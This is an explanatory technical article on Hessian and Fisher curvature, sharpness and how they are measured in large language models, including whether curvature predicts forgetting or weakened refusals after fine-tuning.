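# Loss curvature in fine-tuned language models, and whether it predicts forgetting or loss of safety

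## What are curvature and sharpness, and how could they explain forgetting?

In machine learning, curvature is the rate at which the slope of a model's loss changes as the model's weights move. Sharpness is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on new data, moves the weights away from a point where the model did well on earlier data. The more strongly the loss on the earlier data curves in the direction of that move, the less the weights can move before much of the earlier training is undone. Researchers have used this idea to explain why language models lose older abilities after fine-tuning, and why some of them stop refusing harmful requests.

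### Weights, loss and the stages of training

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its weights are the numbers it uses to calculate those probabilities, and large models have billions of them. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the standard loss for language, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A token given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token given one in a hundred adds 4.6. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one per weight. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so training takes a small step the opposite way, computes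 a new gradient and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

Pretraining applies this procedure to enormous collections of text. The resulting base model mostly just continues text. In an example from Lambert, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush and then continues into unrelated calendar facts, whereas a model with further training answers and stops. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is part of that further training, and it applies the same next-token loss to example requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. The two objectives look similar when written out. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) shows that both act on the log-probabilities of answers, but SFT takes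 its answers from a fixed source, while RL samples them from the model and weights each one by how its reward compares with the others. An early use of RL from human feedback was to make models harmless as well as helpful.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each matrix, the product of two thin matrices. This cut the number of trainable weights for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, by a factor of 10,000. With either method, the update Δ is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it. LoRA only limits the directions in which Δ can point.

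Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities through later training. In the typical case, described in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025), a network that has learned one task trains on a second in the ordinary way and ends up good at the second but no longer at the first. For language models, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, say that fine-tuning has succeeded if the loss on the fine-tuning data is lower than before, and that the model has suffered catastrophic forgetting if the loss on other data is much higher. Some forgetting is the normal outcome, as SFT lowered the general-ability scores of all four one-billion-weight models they trained.

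### Slope, curvature and the Hessian

If a model had only two weights, each pair of values would be a point on a map, and the loss would be the height of the ground there. This surface is called the loss landscape. The gradient describes how the ground slopes at a point, and curvature describes how that slope changes nearby. The bottom of a ravine and a flat plain both have zero gradient, but the ravine has higher curvature because the ground steepens quickly on either side.

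For a model with n weights, the second derivatives of the loss fill an n × n table, the Hessian matrix H. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes when weight j moves. A billion weights would give a billion billion entries, so nobody writes the matrix out, and researchers probe it indirectly. To find the curvature in one direction u, one needs only a single number from it:

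κ(u) = uᵀHu / ‖u‖²

This is the directional curvature. Dividing by the squared length of u makes it independent of u's length. Because H is symmetric, it has n perpendicular eigenvectors, along which the loss curves independently. The curvature along each eigenvector is its eigenvalue. The curvature along any other direction is an average of the eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of the direction's squared length that lies along its eigenvector. The largest eigenvalue is therefore the maximum curvature in any direction, which is the sharpness. The sum of the eigenvalues is the trace of H, and the trace divided by n is the average curvature over all directions. Eigenvalues can also be negative, which means the loss curves downward along those eigenvectors.

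### The approximation behind the forgetting argument

Let θ be the weights before fine-tuning and L the loss on old data. Walk in a straight line from θ to θ + Δ and record the loss along the way. At the start of the walk, the loss changes at the rate ∇L·Δ, the gradient multiplied by the update, and that rate itself changes at the rate ΔᵀHΔ. The arithmetic is then the same as for a car, whose distance travelled is its speed times the time plus half its acceleration times the time squared:

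L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ ∇L·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

This is a second-order Taylor expansion. It leaves out terms that grow with the cube and higher powers of the length of Δ, so it is reliable only for short enough updates, and how short depends on the model. As *The LLM Surgeon* (2023) recounts, the expansion has been used since 1989 for pruning, the removal of weights from a network, where Δ is the change that sets a weight to zero. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) applied it to forgetting in small image classifiers, and *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied it to forgetting in language models. The usual justification for stopping at the second-order term, which *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) also gives, is that SFT changes the weights only slightly.

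Most users of the formula then drop the gradient term. Pretraining consists of stepping against the gradient of the pretraining loss, and after a very large number of steps little of that gradient remains. At an exact minimum it would be zero. What is left of the formula follows from the definition of directional curvature:

forgetting ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ = ½‖Δ‖² κ(Δ)

So, under this approximation, forgetting is half the squared distance the weights moved, times the curvature of the old loss in the direction they moved. An update twice as long in the same direction causes four times as much forgetting.

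Dropping the gradient term is safer for some losses than for others. *The LLM Surgeon* warns that the term may not vanish in practice and adds corrections for it. *MoreauPruner* (2024) objects more specifically that the gradient is near zero on the data the model trained on, but there is no reason to expect this on other data. The benchmarks or harmful requests used to measure old abilities are other data in this sense. The gradient may not be near zero on them, and an update that happens to go against the gradient would improve the old ability.

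Distance and curvature are also hard to treat as separate causes because, as Watts and colleagues note, sharpness can depend on how a network is parameterised. Measuring a weight in units ten times smaller makes every distance along it ten times larger and every curvature along it a hundred times smaller, but the model behaves exactly as before and the product ½ΔᵀHΔ stays the same. A comparison of two models' sharpness that leaves out the distances can therefore be affected by the choice of units.

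### An example with two directions

Suppose the old loss has zero gradient, with curvature 200 along one direction (sharp) and 0.5 along a perpendicular one (flat). An update of length 0.1 along the sharp direction raises the old loss by ½ × 200 × 0.1² = 1.0. An update of the same length along the flat direction raises it by ½ × 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.0025, which is 400 times less.

Real updates mix sharp and flat directions. Suppose 10% of an update's squared length lies along the sharp direction and 90% along the flat one. The directional curvature is 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 20.45, so the loss rises by ½ × 0.01 × 20.45, or about 0.102. The sharp direction contributes 0.1 of that 0.102, or nearly 98%. Two fine-tuning runs could thus move the weights equally far in mostly similar directions, yet differ severalfold in forgetting because one put 2% of its squared length into the sharp direction and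 the other put in 10%.

In the same example, a leftover slope of 0.025 along the update would change the loss by 0.0025. This missing gradient term is negligible next to the loss increase of 1.0 in the sharp direction, but it is as large as the curvature term in the flat direction.

### The Fisher matrix and KL divergence

The drift in a model's outputs can also be measured without reference to any correct answer, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible output, this measure takes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the old model to its probability under the new one, then averages these values, weighted by the old model's probabilities. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

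The gradient term vanishes because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when Δ = 0, and a smooth function has no slope at its minimum. *CoCurve* (2026), a paper on pruning, proves this as a lemma and concludes that curvature is the first term that gives any information about the damage. This holds on any set of prompts and does not depend on long pretraining.

The curvature of the divergence at that point is the Fisher matrix F. To build it, feed the model inputs, sample outputs from the model itself, compute the gradient of the log-probability of each output, multiply that gradient by its own transpose, and average. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, gives the expansion:

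KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

with an error of third order in Δ. To second order it makes no difference which of the two models comes first in the divergence. For a check by hand, take a model with a single weight, the log-odds of refusing a request, and let it refuse with probability 0.9. Its Fisher matrix is the single number 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Moving the weight by 0.1 should produce a divergence of ½ × 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.00045, and the exact value is 0.00044.

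Martens shows that F and H are both averages of the second derivatives of the loss on single examples. H uses the dataset's answers, while F uses answers drawn from the model, so the two are equal if the model's probabilities match those of the data. Unlike H, F never has negative eigenvalues. Many programs compute a third matrix, the empirical Fisher, which puts the dataset's answers into the formula for F. It takes less compute, but Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that it does not in general capture curvature.

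Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method for reducing forgetting, uses the quadratic formula as a penalty. While the network trains on a new task, the method adds ½λ times a sum over all weights to the loss. Each term in the sum is the squared change in a weight times that weight's diagonal entry in the old task's Fisher matrix. In van de Ven's test, an image network learned five small tasks in a row, and the penalty raised its average final accuracy from 69.5% to 84.9%. Because the test intervened on how the weights moved, it supports the idea that movement in sharp directions causes forgetting. However, the network was far smaller than a language model, and the penalty ignores all interactions between weights.

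### Whose curvature, and in which direction?

This research involves three losses, each with its own Hessian, so a direction can be sharp for one loss and flat for another.

The curvature in the forgetting formula is that of the old-data loss, but the new task's curvature also helps determine Δ. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that when the new task's minimum is wide, training reaches an acceptable loss sooner and stops closer to where it began. They trained a small network on two image tasks in succession, choosing settings for each task (dropout, learning rate, batch size) that either favour wide minima or do not. Forgetting of the first task was 19.4 when neither task used the wide-minima settings, 12.5 when only the second did, 4.8 when only the first did, and 1.6 when both did. The first task's settings mattered more, as the formula suggests, but the second task's also had a substantial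 effect. These settings change more than curvature, so the experiment does not isolate its effect.

Loss can also be measured on safety examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the damage as the fall in the average log-probability of the desired answers. It assumes that the model before fine-tuning already gives those answers with exactly the desired probabilities. Under that assumption the damage equals a KL divergence, and for small updates it is ½ΔᵀFΔ, with F computed on the safety examples. But if the model doesn't already refuse perfectly, its safety loss still has a slope, and fine-tuning data can push the model along it. Without the assumption, ½ΔᵀFΔ still measures how far answers to harmful requests have drifted, but that drift can include improvements, such as refusing more often.

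For each of these losses, papers report one of three summaries of curvature. Extending the two-direction example to a million weights shows how much these summaries can differ. Ten directions have curvature 200 and the rest have curvature 0.5. The update still has length 0.1, with a tenth of its squared length in the sharp directions.

| Summary of the old loss's curvature | Value | Rise in loss that it implies |
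|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue (sharpness) | 200 | 1.0, the worst case |
| Average (trace divided by number of weights) | 0.502 | 0.0025, the expected cost of a random direction |
| Directional curvature along the update | 20.45 | 0.102, the cost of this update |

The largest eigenvalue, λ, gives an upper bound on forgetting of ½λ‖Δ‖² for a weight update Δ. Mirzadeh and colleagues derive this bound but note that in a space of many dimensions, an update that is random with respect to the eigenvectors will almost never line up with the sharpest one, so the trace should track forgetting better. Springer and colleagues prove that the expected increase in safety loss from a random update is half the update's squared length times the trace of F, divided by the number of weights, which is close to zero in a large model. Yet fine-tuning on harmless data does weaken refusals, so either actual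 updates are far from random or the quadratic approximation fails somewhere. Of these measures, only the curvature along the update bears directly on which explanation is right.

### What would count as prediction

Curvature along the update can be computed only once the update exists, and by then the loss on the old data can be measured directly. A good match between ½ΔᵀHΔ and the measured rise in loss would therefore explain forgetting, by separating it into distance and curvature, but wouldn't forecast it. Watts and colleagues also point out that the starting model helps determine Δ, so this curvature depends on both the model and the fine-tuning run. A forecast has to use something available earlier, such as the sharpness of the starting model or the curvature along the first few steps, and it has to hold on runs that weren't used to choose the measure.

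Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested whether a local model of fine-tuning can predict forgetting. They followed individual facts through LoRA fine-tuning and recorded each fact's margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the best wrong one. They built the local model by nudging the weights in a few directions and measuring how the margins changed. Its predictions for new nudges correlated with the measured changes at 0.974 to 0.998, but all five of the preregistered predictions they used it to make about forgetting failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any at which they had checked the local model. They also prove that two systems can agree near the starting point, in every derivative up to a chosen order, and still differ in how probable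 a later event is. Their local model used only slopes, but the proof also covers quadratic models, which include curvature.

A rise in loss also doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) measures forgetting as the increase in pretraining loss, the quantity the formula describes. Shenfeld and colleagues measure it as a drop in scores on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Studies of safety mostly use the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. These scores change only when an answer flips from right to wrong, or from refusal to compliance, so the same rise in loss can flip many answers in one model and none in another, depending on how close each was to flipping. Predicting a loss of refusals from curvature therefore also requires separate evidence of how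 safety loss relates to attack success rate.

To be useful, curvature would also have to predict forgetting better than simpler measures, such as the length of the update, which takes almost no compute. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on the new task, accounts for 71% of the variance in forgetting across their language-model runs. Computing it requires no second derivatives or old data. If curvature doesn't improve on predictions from these two measures, it may correlate with forgetting only because aggressive training increases them all, along with forgetting. A stronger test is to change the curvature while holding the distance from the original model and new-task performance fixed, and see whether forgetting changes.

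## How is curvature measured in a model with billions of parameters?

At four bytes per entry, the Hessian of a model with a billion weights would fill four million one-terabyte disks, and using the matrix's symmetry would save only half of that. But the directional curvature uᵀHu / ‖u‖² depends on H only through the vector Hu, which software can compute without forming H. The most faithful methods for large models work by repeating this computation, called a Hessian-vector product.

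### Hessian-vector products

Multiplying H by a direction v gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. The classical method for computing this product, which Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994, differentiates twice. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in ordinary training, first produces the gradient. The program then multiplies the gradient by v to get a single number, the slope of the loss along v. A second round of backpropagation differentiates that number with respect to every weight, which gives Hv exactly.

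Large models make the second round difficult. Granziol (2025) explains in *HessFormer* that it doubles the memory needed for the network's intermediate values. The usual software for splitting a model across many GPUs also discards the record of calculations that the second round needs. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) add in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that fast attention routines typically don't support second derivatives.

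Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, avoid the second round with finite differences. They move the weights a small distance ε along v (a vector of length 1), compute the gradient, do the same in the opposite direction, and compare:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

A Hessian-vector product takes as much computation as two gradients. On eight GPUs, one product for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model took 22 seconds, compared with 90 seconds using the earlier HessFormer software.

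If ε is too large, the curvature itself changes between the two points. If it is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and their difference is mostly rounding error. Granziol and Juarev calculate that the best ε is between 0.001 and 0.01 with 32-bit numbers. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, it is near 0.1, and the error is about a thousand times larger. But in their test on Pythia-160M, a small open model, a few large eigenvalues stood out clearly when ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01 they vanished, and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

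For the curvature along one known direction u of length 1, three values of the loss are enough:

uᵀHu ≈ [L(θ + εu) − 2L(θ) + L(θ − εu)] / ε²

Granziol and Juarev prove that this equals a weighted average of the curvature between the two outer points, with the most weight in the middle. A measurement with a large ε is therefore still meaningful, but it describes the curvature over an interval rather than at a single point.

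### Power iteration, Lanczos and the full spectrum

Power iteration finds the sharpest direction using many Hessian-vector products, one per round. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue gradually dominates. The method returns that eigenvalue and its eigenvector.

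The number of rounds power iteration needs depends on how much larger the top eigenvalue is than the next. If the top two are 200 and 0.5, one round shrinks the unwanted component 400-fold relative to the wanted one. If they are 200 and 190, a hundredfold reduction takes 90 rounds. Kalra and colleagues warn that iterative eigenvalue solvers can need hundreds of rounds and sometimes fail to converge. Plain power iteration also finds the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value. If a model's strongest curvature is downward, as Granziol found in a model with 70 billion weights, the method returns a negative eigenvalue instead of the sharpness.

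Power iteration discards every vector but the latest, whereas the Lanczos method uses them all. From a random unit vector q₁, step k goes as follows:

1. Compute Hqₖ, and record αₖ = qₖᵀHqₖ, the curvature along qₖ.
2. Subtract from Hqₖ the parts that lie along qₖ and along the previous vector.
3. Record the length of what remains as βₖ, and rescale it to length 1 to get the next vector.

After m steps, the α values on the diagonal and the β values beside it form an m × m matrix T, small enough for any computer to find its eigenvalues. The highest and lowest of these approximate the highest and lowest eigenvalues of H, so one run gives several extreme eigenvalues of both signs. A run requires m Hessian-vector products, and in Granziol and Juarev's timings, everything else added less than 2% to the computing time.

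In exact arithmetic, the Lanczos vectors are all perpendicular. Rounding errors gradually make them less so, and the method then finds some eigenvalues again, producing duplicates called "ghosts". Making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones fixes this, but it requires storing every vector, and each has as many entries as the model has weights. Without this correction, Granziol saw several ghosts within 25 steps on a 1.5-billion-weight model, and therefore recommends fewer than 20 steps and often uses 10 for the largest models.

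Stochastic Lanczos quadrature extends the method to estimate the whole spectrum, meaning the share of eigenvalues near each value. It runs Lanczos from a random vector and weights each eigenvalue of T by the squared first entry of its eigenvector. This weight is the share of the starting vector's squared length that lies along eigenvectors of H with eigenvalues near that value. A random vector spreads evenly over H's eigenvectors on average, so the weight also estimates the share of H's eigenvalues near that value. Averaging over several starting vectors reduces the noise. If each entry of the starting vectors is randomly +1 or −1, the average of vᵀHv also estimates the trace.

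The number of matrix-vector products required is the number of starting vectors times the number of steps, and it varies enormously between studies. *WinQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models with low-precision weights, used 200 vectors and 100 steps on a one-billion-weight model, or 20,000 products. For the 70-billion-weight model, Granziol was limited to at most ten steps per run and allotted 24 GPU-hours to each product. Ten steps return ten values to represent 70 billion eigenvalues. In one run, a single value of about 0.01 had practically all the weight in the estimated distribution. Such a run can roughly locate the largest and smallest eigenvalues but provides little information about those in between.

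The spectrum also depends on the text used to compute the loss. Granziol found no outlying eigenvalues on random tokens but several on news articles, and their number grew with the sample size. In Pythia-12B, negative eigenvalues disappeared as the sample of its own training text grew, but large negative ones remained on a different dataset. Granziol and Juarev used 30 times more training text on Pythia-160M but saw little change. No single sample size is therefore reliable for all models. Studies of forgetting often lack the original pretraining text, so they measure the "old loss" on a substitute.

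### The Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher

The Fisher matrix F is easier to compute than H because it needs only first derivatives. To estimate uᵀFu, a program samples answers from the model, computes the slope of each answer's log-probability along u, and averages the squares of those slopes.

H is the sum of two parts. The first comes from how the loss curves as a function of the network's outputs, and the second from how those outputs curve as functions of the weights. For the standard language-model loss, F equals the first part, known as the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, and omits the second. Kunstner and colleagues prove a bound on the second part that approaches zero as the model's errors approach zero.

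The empirical Fisher, which uses the dataset's answers, shrinks as a model fits those answers, even if the curvature stays the same. For example, a model with one weight w might predict wx and have the loss ½r², where r is its error. The curvature of this loss is x², whatever the error. The empirical Fisher is the squared gradient, r²x². Training that reduces the error from 1 to 0.1 therefore leaves the curvature unchanged but divides the empirical Fisher by 100.

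The curvature also falls when computed with probabilities, but more slowly. The model in the earlier example has only one weight, the log-odds of refusing a request. If the dataset's answer is always a refusal, the gradient of the loss has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing.

| Probability of refusing, p | True curvature, p(1 − p) | Empirical Fisher, (1 − p)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
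| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Between the second row and the third, the true curvature falls about ninefold and the empirical Fisher falls a hundredfold. Safety training raises the probability a model assigns to refusals, so the empirical Fisher can make the model look much flatter on refusals than it is, and a comparison of two models may mostly reflect which one fits the refusals better.

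The true and empirical Fisher matrices agree if the model's probabilities match those of the data and there is enough data for the model's size. Pretraining text, where many continuations are plausible, comes closer to meeting these conditions than a small fine-tuning set that the model has seen several times. Kunstner and colleagues consider the conditions unlikely to hold in practice, and point out that sampling one answer per input gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation. Some papers call the empirical version simply "the Fisher", which can make it hard to tell which matrix they used. Programmers have also reimplemented elastic weight consolidation, the penalty method that protects old tasks, using the empirical matrix instead of the true one.

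### K-FAC, random projections and random noise

F has as many entries as H, so methods that need the matrix itself have to compress it. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015, keeps only the blocks of F that pair weights in the same layer. In a layer that multiplies its input a by a weight matrix, the gradient for that matrix is gaᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output. K-FAC averages aaᵀ and ggᵀ separately and approximates the layer's block by their Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one average by every entry of the other. The approximation would be exact if a and g were independent.

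For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the layer's block of the curvature matrix has 281 trillion entries, while K-FAC's two factors together have 34 million. The eigenvalues of the approximate block are products of the factors' eigenvalues, so K-FAC approximates the spectrum of every layer using some ordinary gradient passes and the eigenvalues of two much smaller matrices per layer.

Ignoring the connections between layers can cause large errors. Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessian of a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model by random vectors, with and without the connections between its 28 layers. Leaving them out caused an average error of 94% of the correct result's length. The cosine similarity between the two results was 0.31, where 1 would mean they pointed the same way. For a fine-tuned 1.3-billion-weight coding model, the error was 121% and the similarity was close to zero.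 They tested the true Hessian, not K-FAC's Fisher blocks, and random vectors may behave differently from fine-tuning updates. Still, a layer-by-layer method can't be trusted to give the curvature of an update that changes all layers at once unless its result is checked.

Random projection compresses the gradients instead. A program computes a gradient for each example and multiplies it by a random matrix, which reduces its billions of entries to a few thousand. This approximately preserves the inner products between gradients, which determine the nonzero eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix F. For a one-billion-weight model and 10,000 examples, keeping 4,096 numbers per example means storing 41 million numbers instead of 10 trillion. The result approximates the true Fisher if the answers were sampled from the model and the empirical Fisher if they came from the dataset. Granziol lists K-FAC and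 LoGra, a projection method, among the techniques that people apply to very large models without checking them against real curvature.

An even simpler approach, which needs no gradients, is to add random noise to the weights and measure how much the outputs change. Rofin and colleagues used it to compare pretraining checkpoints of models with up to eight billion weights. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 10⁻⁵ to every weight and measured the KL divergence between the predictions with and without noise, averaged over ten draws. The text was a small sample of the Pile, a public pretraining dataset.

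Since KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ, the expected divergence is ½σ² times the trace of F. The test therefore measures average curvature, although the paper uses it as a proxy for the largest eigenvalue. Rofin and colleagues compared the two on checkpoints of a Pythia model with 14 million weights and found that they rose and fell together. This supports using the proxy, but in a model several hundred times larger the trace could rise while the largest eigenvalue stayed the same. The test also needs more precision than bfloat16 provides. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 0.01 are 0.00006 apart, so rounding would erase nearly all of the noise.

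### Critical sharpness

Noise probes all directions equally, but training moves in a particular one. Kalra and colleagues measure how far the weights can go in that direction before the loss rises. Let d be the direction of the next training step, so that a learning rate of η takes the weights from θ to θ − ηd. A small step lowers the loss, and a large enough one overshoots the valley and raises it. The critical learning rate η_c is the smallest η for which L(θ − ηd) is greater than L(θ), and the critical sharpness is

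λ_c = 2 / η_c

The search for η_c has two stages:

1. **Doubling.** Compute the loss for a guessed η. If it is below the current loss, double η until it is above. If it is already above, halve η until it is below. The last two values bracket η_c.
2. **Bisection.** Compute the loss at the midpoint of the bracket. If it is above the current loss, the midpoint becomes the new upper end, and otherwise the new lower end. Stop when the ends differ by no more than a sixteenth, and take the midpoint.

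Each trial is one forward pass, the same calculation the model does when it predicts text. The previous measurement provides a good first guess, so a search usually takes five or six passes, and only the first search may take many more.

The 2 in the definition comes from the quadratic approximation. With g for the gradient, the change in loss is −η dᵀg + ½η² dᵀHd, which becomes positive when η exceeds 2dᵀg / dᵀHd. Critical sharpness is therefore approximately dᵀHd / dᵀg. In plain gradient descent the step direction is the gradient itself, and the expression becomes

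λ_c ≈ Σ cᵢ²λᵢ / Σ cᵢ²

where λᵢ is an eigenvalue of H and cᵢ is the gradient's component along the matching eigenvector. This is the directional curvature along the gradient, and it equals the largest eigenvalue only if the gradient points entirely along the sharpest direction.

If a tenth of the gradient's squared length lies in the sharp direction of the earlier landscape, which has curvatures of 200 and 0.5, the formula gives a critical sharpness λ_c of 20.45, so η_c is 0.098. In a search that starts at 0.05, the loss falls at 0.05 and rises at 0.1. The search then tries 0.075, 0.0875 and 0.09375, which all lower the loss. After these five passes, the midpoint of the bracket gives a critical sharpness of 20.6, compared with an ordinary sharpness of 200. If the gradient turned further towards the sharp direction, λ_c would rise even though no eigenvalue had changed.

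Kalra and colleagues checked critical sharpness against exact eigenvalues in small networks. In an image classifier trained on the full dataset at every step, the largest eigenvalue rose steadily, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped. In language models with about 100 million weights, critical sharpness followed the relevant largest eigenvalue throughout training. They then applied the measure to OLMo-2 7B, an open seven-billion-weight model that was too large for them to compute exact eigenvalues. The published checkpoints lacked the optimizer's running averages, so the researchers rebuilt the averages over 100 steps, with batches 60 times smaller than in the original training.

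In a variant called relative critical sharpness, the search uses one loss to choose the step and another to evaluate it. Both versions describe only the next training step, whereas forgetting depends on the whole update Δ.

### The curvature that matters under Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its gradient's typical size. Weights with large gradients take smaller steps than they would in plain gradient descent. Kalra and colleagues explain that the stability of training with Adam depends on the preconditioned Hessian, P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2), where P is a diagonal matrix of Adam's divisors.

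Suppose the curvatures of 200 and 0.5 belong to two separate weights, and Adam's divisors for them are 100 and 0.25. Both preconditioned curvatures are then 2, so the direction that is sharp in H limits Adam's learning rate no more than the flat one does. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the sharpness exceeds 2/η, whereas Adam with the common momentum setting of 0.9 and no weight decay becomes unstable when the preconditioned sharpness exceeds 38/η.

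A model can have low preconditioned sharpness and still forget a lot. The H in ½ΔᵀHΔ must be the plain Hessian, because Δ is the actual change in the weights and already includes the effect of Adam's divisors.

### Rescaling the weights

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, made the best-known objection to sharpness out of its dependence on how a network is parameterised. Take a network with two weights that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and let its loss be ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The loss is zero whenever w₁w₂ = 1, and at any such point the Hessian is

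H = [ w₂² 1 ; 1 w₁² ]

with eigenvalues 0 and w₁² + w₂². At (1, 1) the sharpness is 2. At (10, 0.1) it is 100.01, although the network gives the same output for every input. Dinh and colleagues prove the general version for networks with rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying one layer by α and dividing the next by α changes nothing in the output. For any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, some α makes the sharpness as large as one likes.

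Transformers, the architecture of current language models, allow similar changes. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2023) lists several, such as scaling up an attention head's query matrix and scaling down its key matrix. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a larger family, in which any invertible matrix can mix the query dimensions if its inverse is applied to the keys to compensate.

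One reply is to measure the largest rise in loss when each weight may move only in proportion to its size. Andriushchenko and colleagues study this measure, called adaptive sharpness. Near a minimum, it amounts to multiplying each entry of H by the sizes of its two weights before taking the largest eigenvalue. In the two-weight network, every entry becomes 1, and the result is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). *Minimum sharpness* (2021) uses the lowest sharpness that rescaling the weights can produce, which is also 2 here. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher matrix to measure distance, so the length of a move depends on how much it changes the model's output probabilities. Any smooth reparameterization that preserves the outputs leaves this sharpness unchanged. However, as Dinh and colleagues observe, moves that don't change the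 outputs have a length of zero, which makes the measure awkward to compute.

Adaptive sharpness corrects for scaling but not for the mixing of query dimensions, and it still falls when a classifier that is already right on all its training data becomes more confident. Across 56 vision transformers, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. They studied errors on new images rather than forgetting, but their result shows that we need evidence before assuming a scale-adjusted measure predicts an outcome.

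The scale of the weights also matters for forgetting, because optimizers don't rescale their steps to match. Adam moves weights by roughly similar amounts whatever the size of their gradients. Adding 0.01 to both weights raises the loss by 0.0002 at (1, 1) and by 0.005 at (10, 0.1), about 25 times as much. Two models with identical outputs can therefore forget different amounts under the same fine-tuning recipe. A scale-adjusted measure would give both models the same value, while ordinary sharpness would correctly be higher for the more fragile one but would overstate the difference.

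## What do the curvature spectra of pretrained and fine-tuned models look like?

Published Hessian spectra of trained neural networks mostly share one shape. Nearly all the eigenvalues lie close to zero, in a mass called the bulk. A few positive eigenvalues, the outliers, are far larger, and some eigenvalues are negative. Studies of small networks had established this pattern by 2019, and the few spectra published for large language models broadly fit it.

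### A spectrum with 70 billion eigenvalues

The most detailed figures for a large model come from Granziol, who ran ten Lanczos steps on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to imitate a larger one. Granziol used the next-token loss on a quarter of wikitext-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. In the table, multiplying each value's weight by 70 billion gives roughly the number of directions with curvature near that value.

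| Estimated eigenvalue | Weight | Approximate number of directions |
|---|---|---|
| −82,222 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.6 |
| −81,375 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.8 |
| −50,411 | 4.9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.3 |
| −36,873 | 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.4 |
| −22,339 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.2 |
| −7,015 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 14 |
| 0.0145 | 1.0000 | almost 70 billion |
| 4,249 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 26 |
| 11,932 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 |
| 21,408 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.6 |

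About 50 of the 70 billion directions lie outside the bulk. If the gradient is zero, an update of length 0.01 inside the bulk raises the loss by less than 0.000001, while one of the same length along the sharpest direction raises it by about 1.07. If only one millionth of an update's squared length lies in the sharpest direction, that direction adds 0.021 to the directional curvature, more than the 0.0145 from the whole bulk.

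In the forgetting formula, directions with negative curvature lower the predicted loss and can cancel the increase from sharp directions, so a low directional curvature may be the sum of large effects of opposite sign. This cancellation can only hold over a short distance, because the loss can't go below zero. If the loss is 2, a curvature of −82,222 would bring it to zero within a distance of 0.007, so the quadratic approximation has to fail before then.

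Granziol finds it strange that a trained model's loss would still fall so steeply in some directions. The choice of text may be one reason, since Pythia-12B's large negative eigenvalues persisted only on text from outside its training set.

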